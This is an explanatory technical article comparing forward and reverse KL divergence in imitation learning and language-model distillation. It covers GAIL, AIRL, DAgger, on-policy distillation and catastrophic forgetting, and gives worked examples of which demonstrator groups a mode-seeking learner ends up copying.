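These comparisons used exact probabilities, so they show which policy is best under each divergence but not whether a learner can find that policy from samples. Ke and colleagues therefore also estimated the divergences from samples. For the policies that scored best, the estimates of forward KL and Jensen–Shannon were often far too low, more so than those of reverse KL, possibly because a learner's own runs contain no examples of the behavior it leaves out. When the researchers trained policies by reinforcement learning on estimated divergences, the reverse-KL version again settled on one mode, while the other two blended the modes.

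The results fit the theory, but an estimator has little to learn with only three actions or nine squares. In the three-action test, the policy class also excluded the expert's policy, which would have minimized every divergence.

Ke and colleagues then compared their reverse-KL method with GAIL on six simulated robots. Their method reached a higher reward on three (Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah) and about the same on the others. However, each expert was a trained policy with a single mode, so the experiment couldn't test how the methods handle varied demonstrators. Both methods also learned very slowly until the researchers added the task's true reward, which an imitation learner would not normally have, with a weight of 0.2.

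### The argument for repeating one behavior

As the first section mentioned, Ke and colleagues think a learner that can't match its demonstrators fails more safely by repeating something they have shown. Arenz and Neumann (2020) choose reverse KL for the same reason in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*. Ke and colleagues add that many tasks need only one good solution, and that learning every mode can be very slow.

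This argument is good when every demonstrated behavior is acceptable on its own, as with passing on the left or on the right. It is weaker when one mode is reckless driving, because repeating that mode can also achieve a fairly low reverse KL. The argument also applies to the true divergence, whereas a learner that relies on an estimate avoids only the behavior that its classifier can distinguish from the demonstrators'.

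### Asking the demonstrator

A live demonstrator can supply some of the missing information. For a single demonstrator, the environment's dynamics cancel in reverse KL, as they do in forward KL, so the divergence depends only on the action probabilities in the states the learner visits. The learner can therefore drive, record the states it visits, and ask the demonstrator what they would have done there.

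Ke and colleagues propose two methods based on this. The first trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's answers from the learner's actions in the same states. The classifier no longer has to learn how often each of them visits a state, which makes the ratio much simpler. The second uses the inequality log x ≤ x − 1 to replace the logarithm of the ratio with the ratio minus one. This bound is loose, but it penalizes rare behavior even more heavily. For the first section's policies A and M, the bound is 0.97 and 7.37, while the reverse KL is 0.63 and 0.90. The learner uses the estimated ratio as the penalty for choosing an action and trains on all the penalties collected so far, without reinforcement learning.

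They prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies has a reverse KL of at most about

T × [(1 + 1/c) γ + ε]

where T is the number of decisions in a run, γ is the error in the estimated ratios, ε is the cost of a limited policy class, and c is the smallest probability that the demonstrator gives to any action in any state. If the demonstrator would take some action once in a million times, the bound multiplies the estimation error by about a million. If the demonstrator would never take it, c is zero and the guarantee disappears. Yet actions that demonstrators never take are the ones that reverse KL is supposed to exclude. Ke and colleagues analyze both methods only in theory.

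When the demonstrators vary, someone also has to decide which of them to ask. In the earlier example, reckless drivers supplied about half the data from a bend at 150 km/h but only 2 percent overall, so asking a random driver what to do at that speed would give a different answer from the pool's data there.

### Replacing the game with a bound

As the previous section showed, a learner that fully optimizes an adversarial reward can switch modes every round, because the reward is valid only near the policy that produced it. Arenz and Neumann fix this by penalizing departures from the old policy. To do this, they add the log of the old policy's action probability to the reward and give the new policy an entropy bonus.

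In the previous section's example, the demonstrators split evenly between left and right, and the learner goes left 60 percent of the time. The reward log(p/q) is then −0.18 for left and 0.22 for right. Adding log 0.6 to the reward for left and log 0.4 to the reward for right makes both rewards −0.69. Since the rewards are now equal and the entropy bonus is highest for an even split, the learner matches the demonstrators after one round, however far it had to move.

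Over longer runs, the new objective corresponds to an upper bound on reverse KL that is exact for the old policy. Any policy that lowers the bound therefore lowers reverse KL too, even after a large update. Arenz and Neumann prove that repeating the procedure leads to a stationary point of reverse KL, which may not be the best policy. The proof assumes a perfect estimate of the density ratio. The method removes the instability of the adversarial game, but it doesn't supply the missing information about the demonstrators.

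AIRL is already a method of this kind. It was originally justified through maximum likelihood, which corresponds to forward KL, but Arenz and Neumann show that its gradient agrees with the maximum-likelihood gradient only once the learner matches the demonstrators.

Arenz and Neumann also derived a new method, O-NAIL, which learns from recordings alone. On four simulated robots, it seemed to outperform both behavior cloning and ValueDice, an adversarial method that can also work offline. On HalfCheetah, O-NAIL made 10,000 policy updates per round, whereas ValueDice worked best with one. Arenz and Neumann caution that they had not set out to show a practical advantage. O-NAIL also failed when it started from a random policy instead of a behavior-cloned one. If the learner's behavior hardly overlaps with the demonstrators', a well-trained classifier separates the two so sharply that its output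 no longer indicates how to improve the policy. Each robot had a single expert, so these experiments don't show which modes O-NAIL would keep.

### Looking for the peak

*ABC* (Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues, 2022) combines behavior cloning with a discriminator. The method, Adversarial Behavioral Cloning, never runs the learner in the environment. It first trains the discriminator to distinguish the demonstrators' actions from random actions in the same states. It then trains the policy, which outputs one action per state, to raise that action's discriminator score. Periodically, it adds the policy's own actions to the random ones and retrains the discriminator.

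When the comparison actions are uniformly random, an ideal discriminator gives its highest score where the demonstrators' actions are most concentrated, so the policy moves to a peak. Minimizing reverse KL with a narrow policy of fixed width would have much the same effect. The connection to reverse KL is less clear once the comparison actions include the policy's own, and Hudson and colleagues leave it open.

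They tested the method on two kinds of mixed data. In a navigation task, half of the 2,000 demonstrations went to one corner and half to another, and a run ended if the agent entered a square in the middle. In the other task, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned from 200 runs by a trained expert and 100 by a policy that acted at random.

| Training data | Reward, behavior cloning | Reward, ABC |
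|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one corner | 758 | 778 |
| Navigation, other corner | 779 | 751 |
| Navigation, both corners | 0.22 | 758 |
| Hopper, expert only | 631 | 622 |
| Hopper, expert and random runs | 10 | 527 |

The navigation result mostly repeats the lesson about policy classes, because the cloned policy was a Gaussian that averaged the two directions. A flow or mixture policy might have done as well as ABC. The Hopper result is more interesting because even a perfect memoryless clone would act at random about a third of the time near the start of a run, where the expert's and the random policy's states overlap. ABC avoided this because its policy can output only one action in each state, and that action was close to the expert's. Reverse KL with an unrestricted policy class would have reproduced the random actions too, so the benefit came from combining a search for the peak with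 a policy limited to a single action.

### A teacher that reports its probabilities

A language model writes text one *token* (usually a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In *distillation*, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger. The teacher can compute how likely it would have been to write any text the student produces, however unusual, so minimizing reverse KL doesn't require a discriminator.

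The standard version is *on-policy distillation*. The student writes a response, the teacher computes its probabilities for each next token, and training reduces the reverse KL between the two sets of probabilities. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, show that this amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward

log p(token) − log q(token)

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. This is the AIRL reward with exact probabilities in place of a classifier's estimate. The training of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, three families of Chinese language models, includes on-policy distillation.

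In principle, one could use the same approach for a pool of human demonstrators by cloning them into a large model and then distilling that model with reverse KL. But the student would stay close to the clone, which may give some probability to things that no demonstrator did. For example, Laplace's rule gave a crash a probability of 1/103 after a hundred runs without one. If the student crashed in 10 percent of runs, those crashes would add only 0.23 nats to its reverse KL from the clone, even if the true drivers never crash.

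### Do both directions produce the same student?

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argue that the usual contrast between mode-covering and mode-seeking doesn't apply to distillation. A language model can assign any probabilities to a list of tokens, so forward and reverse KL have the same minimizer, as in the first section's case where the policy class contains the demonstrator mixture. *SelecTKD* (2025) derives the same result. In Wu and colleagues' toy examples, minimizing either divergence matched the teacher after 200 to 250 passes through the data.

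They found that the directions differ earlier in training. Forward KL first fits the *head* of the distribution, the tokens that the teacher considers likely, and reverse KL first fits the *tail*. Suppose the text so far is "The car passed on the", and the two models give these probabilities for the next word:

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
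| left | 0.500 | 0.05 | +0.45 | +0.15 |
| right | 0.499 | 0.90 | −0.40 | +0.02 |
| roof | 0.001 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.17 |

(The push is the negative gradient with respect to each word's logit.)

Forward KL mainly restores the probability of "left", while reverse KL most strongly lowers the probability of "roof". *ToDi*, by Jung, Yoon and colleagues, similarly found that forward KL raises the probability of tokens the student underestimates and reverse KL lowers the probability of those it overestimates. If training stops early, a student trained with reverse KL may therefore produce fewer odd words than one trained with forward KL, even though both would eventually stop producing them.

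Wu and colleagues also found small differences with real models. They distilled two pairs, with 10 or 20 passes through the data, and measured how closely the students' answers overlapped with reference answers. Reverse KL scored higher than forward KL in five of six comparisons, but never by more than 1.7 points out of 100. A method that shifts weight between the two, depending on whether the head or the tail fits worse, scored higher than either in all six. That would be surprising if forward and reverse KL had already produced the same student, so the differences early in training evidently mattered.

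*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) replies that the equivalence holds only if the student has enough capacity and training reaches the exact optimum, conditions that distillation rarely meets. A student can produce any probabilities for one context, but it uses the same weights for all contexts, so a small student can't match a large teacher in every one.

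Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, demonstrate this with a simple model that has one shared set of weights and a vocabulary of 64 tokens. With few contexts, every divergence gives nearly the same student. With many, the student can't match the teacher, and the direction affects how random it becomes. They prove that at a local optimum of forward KL, averaged over the training data,

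H(student) = H(teacher) + KL(teacher || student)

where H is the average entropy of the next token. A student that remains 0.2 nats away from its teacher is therefore also 0.2 nats more random. The result covers ordinary training on text too, if one treats the writers as the teacher.

There is no such formula for reverse KL, which usually makes the student less random than the teacher. But in the simple model, it made the student more random than the teacher when there were too many contexts or the teacher's probabilities were very spread out. Reverse KL equals a penalty for choosing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, minus the student's entropy. When many tokens are about equally likely under the teacher, the penalty is nearly the same for all of them, so minimizing the divergence mostly means raising the entropy. Zucchet and Linderman did not see this reversal on average in real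 language models, though they expect it in some contexts.

Wu and colleagues are therefore right about a student that can match its teacher and trains for long enough, but their critics are right about the students people usually train.

### More consistent answers, and much longer ones

Whether forward or reverse KL works better depends partly on the measure. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) recommends forward KL because, when a model with 1.82 billion parameters was distilled into one with 546 million, the student's log loss on text was 2.42 nats with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. But log loss is itself a forward-KL measure, so this test favors mode-covering students.

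Zhao and colleagues instead measured whether students solved mathematics problems. They distilled Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into one with 0.6 billion, and varied the direction of KL independently of the source of the training text. Reverse KL raised accuracy by an average of 2.45 percentage points across all comparisons. The table gives their results on MATH500, a standard set of problems, for the 4-billion-parameter teacher and students trained on their own text. Each student had three attempts at every problem.

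| Training length | Direction | Average accuracy | Solved at least once | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | Forward KL | 34.3% | 55.6% | 3,876 tokens |
| 128 tokens | Reverse KL | 42.7% | 55.3% | 2,482 tokens |
| 4,096 tokens | Forward KL | 46.4% | 60.7% | 2,031 tokens |
| 4,096 tokens | Reverse KL | 47.4% | 60.0% | 8,189 tokens |

With short training texts, the student trained with reverse KL answered correctly more often, but the share of problems it could solve at all did not increase. It mostly gave correct answers more consistently on problems that the other student also solved sometimes. One would hope for this predictability from a mode-seeking objective.

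With long training texts, the advantage in accuracy almost disappeared and the student's entropy fell close to zero, meaning that each token became highly predictable. The student lost the ability to finish its answers. They averaged 8,189 tokens when the limit was 8,192, so the test cut off nearly all of them. The student's low entropy also made it a poor starting point for further training with rewards, during which its accuracy fell while the forward-KL student's rose.

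Reverse KL does not always cause this collapse. Zhao and colleagues started with short training texts and lengthened them only while the student's entropy stayed above a threshold. Across four sets of problems, this reduced the average answer length from 8,185 tokens to 2,688 and raised accuracy from 36.4 to 40.0 percent. A weighted sum of forward and reverse KL also prevented the collapse with little or no loss of accuracy, but only when forward KL had most of the weight. With equal weights, the answers still grew too long.

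## Separating the direction of the divergence from training on the learner's own states

Adversarial imitation usually beats behavior cloning when demonstrations are scarce, but its more mode-seeking divergence may not be the reason, because the two approaches also differ in what they compare. Cloning compares actions only in states that the demonstrators visited, while GAIL and AIRL also compare how often the demonstrators and the learner visit each state. Comparing cloning with AIRL changes both factors at once, so it can't show which one matters.

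### Keeping forward KL and adding the learner's states

The forward KL between an expert's occupancy measure ρ_E and the learner's occupancy measure ρ splits into two parts:

KL(ρ_E(s,a) || ρ(s,a)) = KL(ρ_E(s) || ρ(s)) + E[KL(π_E(·|s) || π(·|s))]

The last term is an average over the expert's states, so it is the objective of behavior cloning. The term before it compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state. Behavior cloning omits this term, which can be large even when individual action errors are small, because they compound.

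Ghasemipour and colleagues designed FAIRL, their forward-KL variant of AIRL, to minimize the whole sum. FAIRL therefore uses the same direction of KL as cloning but also matches states, as AIRL does with the reverse KL.

The researchers wanted to test two possible reasons for the success of adversarial methods. One was that rewards in common tasks depend more on the state than on the action, so it is important to reach the right states. The other was that mode-seeking helps when data is scarce, because a good learner should produce trajectories that the expert would be likely to produce.

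The experiments used one trained expert for each of four simulated robots. The training data were every twentieth state-action pair from 4, 16 or 32 of the expert's runs. Every method used the same policy network, whose output is a single Gaussian squeezed into the allowed range of actions. The table gives the average total reward over three random seeds when the policy takes the action at the peak of this distribution.

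| Demonstrations | Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| 4 | AIRL | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| 4 | FAIRL | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| 16 | Cloning | 641 | 258 | 656 | 2,543 |
| 16 | AIRL | 8,132 | 5,811 | 4,499 | 3,417 |
| 16 | FAIRL | 8,275 | 6,267 | 4,824 | 3,429 |
| 32 | Cloning | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
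| 32 | AIRL | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| 32 | FAIRL | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| 32 | DAgger (explained below) | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

FAIRL did far better than cloning in every comparison, so reverse KL can't be necessary for the improvement. It also scored higher than AIRL in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and in all 12 when the policies sampled their actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues don't conclude that forward KL is better, because in their experience either method can score higher with enough tuning.

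They conclude that matching states explains most of the gain and that their results neither support nor refute the hypothesis about mode-seeking. Each robot had one expert with essentially one way of moving, so there were no other modes to cover or drop.

The evidence for matching states has weaknesses too. FAIRL's updates don't follow the gradient of forward KL even with an ideal discriminator (see the section on adversarial imitation), so FAIRL is an imperfect stand-in for that objective. Both adversarial methods also used the simulator during training, and cloning did not. Cloning got worse on Walker as the number of demonstrations rose from 4 to 32, which suggests that scarce data was not its only problem.

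### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, trains on the learner's own states without a discriminator. It needs an expert who can answer questions during training:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations by behavior cloning.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain the policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

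In its simplest form, DAgger minimizes the forward KL between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, averaged over the states that the expert and all earlier versions of the learner visited. If a learner drifts off the road in a driving task, the next dataset includes the expert's actions for getting back. Yue and colleagues used a similar idea when they had a person take over from their game-playing model to get it out of bad situations.

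DAgger had the highest score on all four robots, which shows that forward KL can work very well on the learner's states. But DAgger also received much more data than cloning. Its expert labeled 8,000 states in each of 200 rounds, or 1.6 million in total. The 32 demonstrations were runs of up to 1,000 steps, so they contain at most 1,600 state-action pairs after thinning. A fairer test would also give cloning 1.6 million pairs.

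DAgger corrects mistakes that arise because the learner reaches unfamiliar states. It doesn't prevent averaging, which can happen in a state that every demonstrator has visited. If the hundred drivers show DAgger's learner what to do in front of the obstacle, a policy that outputs a single Gaussian will still steer toward the middle.

### Four combinations

The direction of KL and the choice of states are thus separate decisions, and each combination has at least one method:

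| | Demonstrators' states only | States the learner visits |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward KL** | Behavior cloning | DAgger; FAIRL, approximately |
| **Reverse KL** | Distillation with reverse KL on the teacher's text; ABC, approximately | AIRL; on-policy distillation with reverse KL |

People tend to compare the top-left and bottom-right combinations, which are the two that result from comparing whole trajectories (see the section on behavior cloning). Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, make this point about language models and add that this derivation doesn't show that the usual pairings work better than the other two.

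Reverse KL requires the demonstrator's probabilities, which human recordings don't contain. Language models trained to imitate another model therefore provide the cleanest comparisons of all four combinations of KL direction (forward or reverse) and training states (the teacher's or the learner's).

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The same confound appears in research on language models. *Supervised fine-tuning*, a form of behavior cloning, trains a model further on answers from people or another model. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards the correct ones. Either can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses old skills while learning a new one.

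*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy on those questions by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 14.6 points and left the other tasks almost unchanged. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reported the same pattern for language models and for a robot policy that learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

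Chen and colleagues offer mode-seeking as an intuition for this result. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the initial model π₀. With reward r and penalty weight β, the best policy is

π*(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β)

and maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL from the learner to π*. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the same derivation and explanation.

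Chen and colleagues tested whether a mode-seeking objective abandons old skills by simulating an old and a new skill as two bell curves. When the learner was a single curve, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old skill under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the learner had two curves, forward KL moved probability away from the old skill, and the learner lost 0.12 of that overlap. Reverse KL shifted only the curve meant for the new skill and left the old one largely intact.

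The trouble with this explanation is that the two objectives usually have different targets as well as different directions. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyze a learner that gives weight w to an old skill and 1 − w to a new one. If the skills don't overlap and the training data shows only the new one, the forward KL is

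−log(1 − w) + constant

The forward-KL loss is lowest at w = 0, where w is the learner's weight on the old skill, so the learner forgets that skill completely. The reverse-KL learner keeps the old skill, but its target includes that skill. If 20 percent of the forward-KL learner's data also showed the old skill, its best w would be 0.2. Reverse KL toward a target with only the new skill would be infinite for any w above zero. In this model, what the learner keeps depends on the target, and both directions give the same best w for the same target.

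Experiments also count against the reverse-KL explanation. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the initial model, and in most cases forgetting hardly changed. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty. Without one, the formula for π* no longer defines a target, so there is no reverse KL for training to minimize.

Both groups found that on-policy data mattered more. In one of Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on its own correct answers retained old skills about as well as one trained with full reinforcement learning. A model trained on other models' answers, including wrong ones to avoid, forgot roughly as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues had a model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained it on the correct ones with the ordinary log loss. It forgot little or nothing, while a model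 trained only on answers written before training began forgot a lot.

A small example shows why training on a model's own answers may change it less. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 50 percent of the time, correct answer B 10 percent, and a wrong answer 40 percent. If we keep only its correct answers, 83 percent are A and 17 percent are B. The KL from this new distribution to the old one is log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution with only correct answers is closer by this measure. A teacher who always gives answer B would move the model by log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats.

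If forgetting depends on how close the trained model stays to the initial one, the training data need not come from the learner. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a small image-classification task by choosing fixed labels that were correct but as close as possible to the initial model's predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Across their language-model experiments, the KL between the initial and trained models explained about 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case in which reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier skill despite a larger KL.

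### Varying one thing at a time

Piskorz and colleagues tested all four combinations in the grid by distilling 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. They varied the direction of KL, the source of the training text, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

The learning rate had by far the largest effect on forgetting. At the lower rate, average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of the direction of the divergence or the source of the text.

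Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, then revisited the experiments of Chen and Shenfeld. In the case where Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from supervised fine-tuning, changing the learning rate and batch size let it match reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. In another case, gentler settings lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but reduced the loss on old ones by 9.27 points. An on-policy alternative was less sensitive to these settings, but it could also cause severe forgetting when tuned only for the new task. In a smaller study, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) found that mild supervised fine-tuning caused almost no forgetting, while an aggressive version damaged both old and new skills.

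The experiments therefore suggest that large updates are the main cause of forgetting. On-policy data makes forgetting easier to avoid, and there is little evidence that the direction of the KL divergence matters much.

The direction of the divergence had a clearer effect on what the students learned. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy across settings ranged from 71 to 73 percent with forward KL and from 35 to 72 percent with reverse KL. Each component of the forward-KL gradient with respect to the logits lies between −1 and 1, while reverse KL can produce very large updates when the student gives high probability to a token that has almost none under the teacher. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), changing only the direction from forward to reverse lowered accuracy on new facts from 38 to 11 percent.

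Forward KL also preserved more variety. Among students with similar accuracy on a single attempt, those trained with forward KL solved more arithmetic problems within ten attempts. Training with on-policy text improved performance on a harder version of the task under both directions of KL.

In an experiment closer to the problem of varied demonstrators, Piskorz and colleagues instructed the teacher to reason in Spanish, although the students normally answered in English. Students from three of the four combinations switched almost entirely to Spanish, but those trained with reverse KL on their own text mostly kept to English. The researchers suggest that when a student had already begun in English, the teacher still assigned a high probability to an English continuation, so the student could match that mode without matching the Spanish one. The result depended on the combination of the divergence's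 direction and the states used in training. The student avoided its teacher's habit by keeping its own, which would not help if the student's habit were the dangerous one.

### What a decisive experiment would need

None of these experiments uses varied human demonstrators while separately controlling the direction of the divergence and the states used for training. A decisive experiment would record many people who differ in skill and take clearly different routes through the same situations, and would label each recording with its demonstrator. It would train one policy class under all four combinations of direction and state source, with equal effort spent tuning the learning rate for each. The class should be expressive enough to keep the routes separate but not enough to match the pooled demonstrations exactly, because both directions would have the same ideal solution if an exact match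 were possible.

The hardest part would be getting the demonstrators' probabilities in states that only the learner reached. If 2 percent of drivers would brake in some state, researchers would need to ask roughly 150 of them to have a 95 percent chance of hearing that answer at least once. An easier method would be to fit a separate model to each person and treat these models as the demonstrators, since their probabilities are known exactly. Researchers could then measure how often each learner takes each demonstrated route, how often it does something no demonstrator would do, and how many of its runs contain at least one reckless decision.

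## Which demonstrators survive when a policy concentrates

A learner that can't reproduce all its demonstrators has to neglect some of them. Under reverse KL, we can find which ones with a short calculation that includes no term for the demonstrators' skill or safety.

### The price of leaving a group out

Suppose the demonstrators fall into groups whose behavior never overlaps. Group k supplies a share w_k of the data, and the learner imitates that group in a share v_k of its runs. The reverse KL then splits into two sums:

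KL(learner || demonstrators) = Σ v_k log(v_k / w_k) + Σ v_k c_k

The fitting cost c_k is the reverse KL between the learner's imitation of group k and the real group. If every imitation is perfect, only the sum with the shares remains. A learner that keeps some groups in their original proportions then pays minus the logarithm of their combined share. With shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the costs in nats are:

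| What the learner keeps | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups at their shares | 0 | 0 |
| All but the 10% group | 0.11 | infinite |
| All but the 30% group | 0.36 | infinite |
| Only the 60% group | 0.51 | infinite |
| Only the 30% group | 1.20 | infinite |
| Only the 10% group | 2.30 | infinite |

Under reverse KL, a learner that can copy only one or two groups of demonstrators does best to copy the largest one or two.

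Fitting errors can change this order. If the learner can choose its shares freely but imitates some groups badly, its best v_k under reverse KL is proportional to w_k × exp(−c_k), where c_k is the fitting error for group k. Each nat of error has the same effect as dividing the group's data by about 2.7. Under forward KL, the best v_k is always w_k, however poor the imitation.

Some groups of demonstrators are easier to fit because their members all do the same thing. A policy that outputs a very narrow distribution of fixed width, and so in practice takes one action per state, does best at the highest peak of the pooled distribution. The height of a group's peak depends on its consistency as well as its size. Suppose 99 percent of the demonstrators move a seven-jointed arm with some variation in each joint, and the other 1 percent have a bad habit that varies half as much in each joint. If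 the joints vary independently, the smaller variation raises the bad habit's peak by a factor of 2⁷, or 128. That peak is then higher than the majority's (1.28 against 0.99), so the policy copies the 1 percent.

A policy that concentrates can also drop good demonstrators because their behavior varies. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) introduced D3IL, a robot benchmark that includes a task in which an arm has to pass six obstacles. People recorded 96 successful demonstrations, four for each of 24 routes. If five more demonstrations had all hit the same obstacle in the same way, 95 percent of the demonstrations would still succeed, but the crash would be the largest mode. A learner with room for only one mode would have a lower reverse KL if it crashed every time than if it followed any successful route.

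### Experts, careless drivers and reckless drivers

Suppose expert drivers crash in 0.1 percent of runs, careless drivers in 1 percent and reckless drivers in 20 percent. The table shows how much it matters which group is largest, by comparing a learner that copies every group in proportion to its share of the demonstrations with one that copies only the largest group.

| 60% of data | 30% | 10% | Crash rate, all groups | Crash rate, largest group | Reverse KL of copying only the experts |
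|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Careless | Reckless | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.51 |
| Careless | Expert | Reckless | 2.6% | 1% | 1.20 |
| Careless | Reckless | Expert | 6.6% | 1% | 2.30 |
| Reckless | Expert | Careless | 12.1% | 20% | 1.20 |

Concentrating helps in the first three cases because the reckless drivers are a minority. In the last case it makes the learner worse than the pool. In the two middle cases the learner becomes safer but stops imitating the experts. Where the experts are the smallest group, a learner that can cover two groups would also drop them first.

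A majority in the whole dataset may also be a minority in the states that matter. In the earlier example, the few reckless drivers supplied slightly more than half of the data for the bend at 150 km/h. A learner that keeps only the most common action in each state would drive carefully almost everywhere but recklessly at that bend every time.

### Training may stop at a smaller group

Other things being equal, the best policy under reverse KL copies the largest group of demonstrators. Training may not find that policy, because the result also depends on the initialization, as Ke and colleagues note.

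Suppose 60 percent of drivers steer about 10 degrees left, 40 percent steer about 10 degrees right, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1 degree. The learner's policy is a bell curve of the same width, and training adjusts only its center. The loss is 0.51 nats if the learner copies the left-hand group and 0.92 nats if it copies the right-hand group. Between the two groups, the loss rises to about 43 nats because almost nobody steers at those angles. A learner that starts by copying the right-hand group therefore stays there, since any small step to the left increases the loss.

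The starting angle that separates the two outcomes is only 0.02 degrees from the middle. Even if 90 percent of drivers went left, it would be 0.13 degrees from the middle. If the learner's starting angle were equally likely to be anywhere between the two groups, it would then end up imitating the 10 percent minority in 49 percent of training runs. The shares have almost no influence here on which solution training finds, although they determine which one is best.

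### Removing bad demonstrations by trusting the majority

Several methods concentrate the policy on purpose, on the assumption that good behavior is common and mistakes are rare. *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) first clones all the data. It then trains a new policy on the same data, weighting each recorded action by the probability the previous policy gave it, and repeats this several times. Each round uses the ordinary log loss, so it still minimizes forward KL, but toward a target that the weights have narrowed.

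If p is the pool's probability for an action and the policy is flexible enough, the policy is proportional to p² after the second round, p³ after the third, and so on. After the five rounds that Sasaki and Yamashina used, three actions with shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent would have probabilities of 97, 3 and 0.01 percent. Low-temperature sampling, covered in the next section, has the same effect.

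They tested the method on four simulated robots, using data from an expert that sometimes switched to a worse policy. When the bad behavior was random, plain cloning averaged 0.20 on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 1 is the expert. Averaging five cloned policies raised the score to 0.44, and the full method, which also combines five policies, reached 0.75. The reweighting helped, but a good part of the gain came from using several policies.

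Results were worse when the bad behavior was one fixed action, which forms a sharp peak. Sasaki and Yamashina acknowledge that their method will fit the bad behavior if it is the main mode, either because it is frequent or because its peak is sharper. A shared bad habit is more likely than random mistakes to become the main mode because it concentrates on a few actions, while random mistakes spread over many.

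*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* repairs unusual data instead of giving it less weight. Its filter compares each recorded state and action with its neighbors and treats the most typical half as clean. Diffusion models trained on that half then correct much of the rest. When noise corrupted 20 percent of the states and actions, the method raised a robot arm's success rate at picking up an object from 44 to 91 percent. It assumes that at least half of the data is clean, which the paper calls the "majority-clean assumption".

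The filter can also remove too much data. When it treated only 40 percent of the data as reliable, the success rate fell to 33 percent. The paper warns that a simple test for rarity would discard rare but essential actions, such as closing the gripper on the object, along with the errors. The method also isn't designed to correct demonstrations that are free of noise but poor, which is the usual problem with careless or reckless demonstrators.

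Some problem definitions require most of the demonstrations to be good. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) lets an adversary change any fraction of the data below one half. If a pool of drivers were split 60 to 40, a filter based only on frequency would remove the 40 percent, whether the majority were careful or reckless.

### When most of the data is bad

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, tested imitation learning when good demonstrations are a small minority. They trained a good policy for each of four simulated robots and saved an early, much worse version of it. Six artificial demonstrators mixed data from the two, with 5 to 15 percent from the good policy. The table gives average rewards over five random seeds. RIL is a method from Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2021), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*,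 which trains classifiers on labels that the classifiers themselves produce. According to Pan, Lu and colleagues, it assumes that most demonstrations are good.

| Robot | Bad policy | Good policy | Cloning | GAIL | RIL | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 6,766 | 1,473 | 1,440 | 2 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 15,948 | 3,754 | 3,163 | 964 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 340 | 28 | 37 | 45 | 195 |
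| Walker | 554 | 5,639 | 437 | 738 | 1,140 | 2,962 |

Cloning and GAIL end up close to the bad policy that supplied 90 percent of their data. RIL does far worse than cloning on Ant and HalfCheetah but better on the other two robots, so relying on the majority is probably not its only problem.

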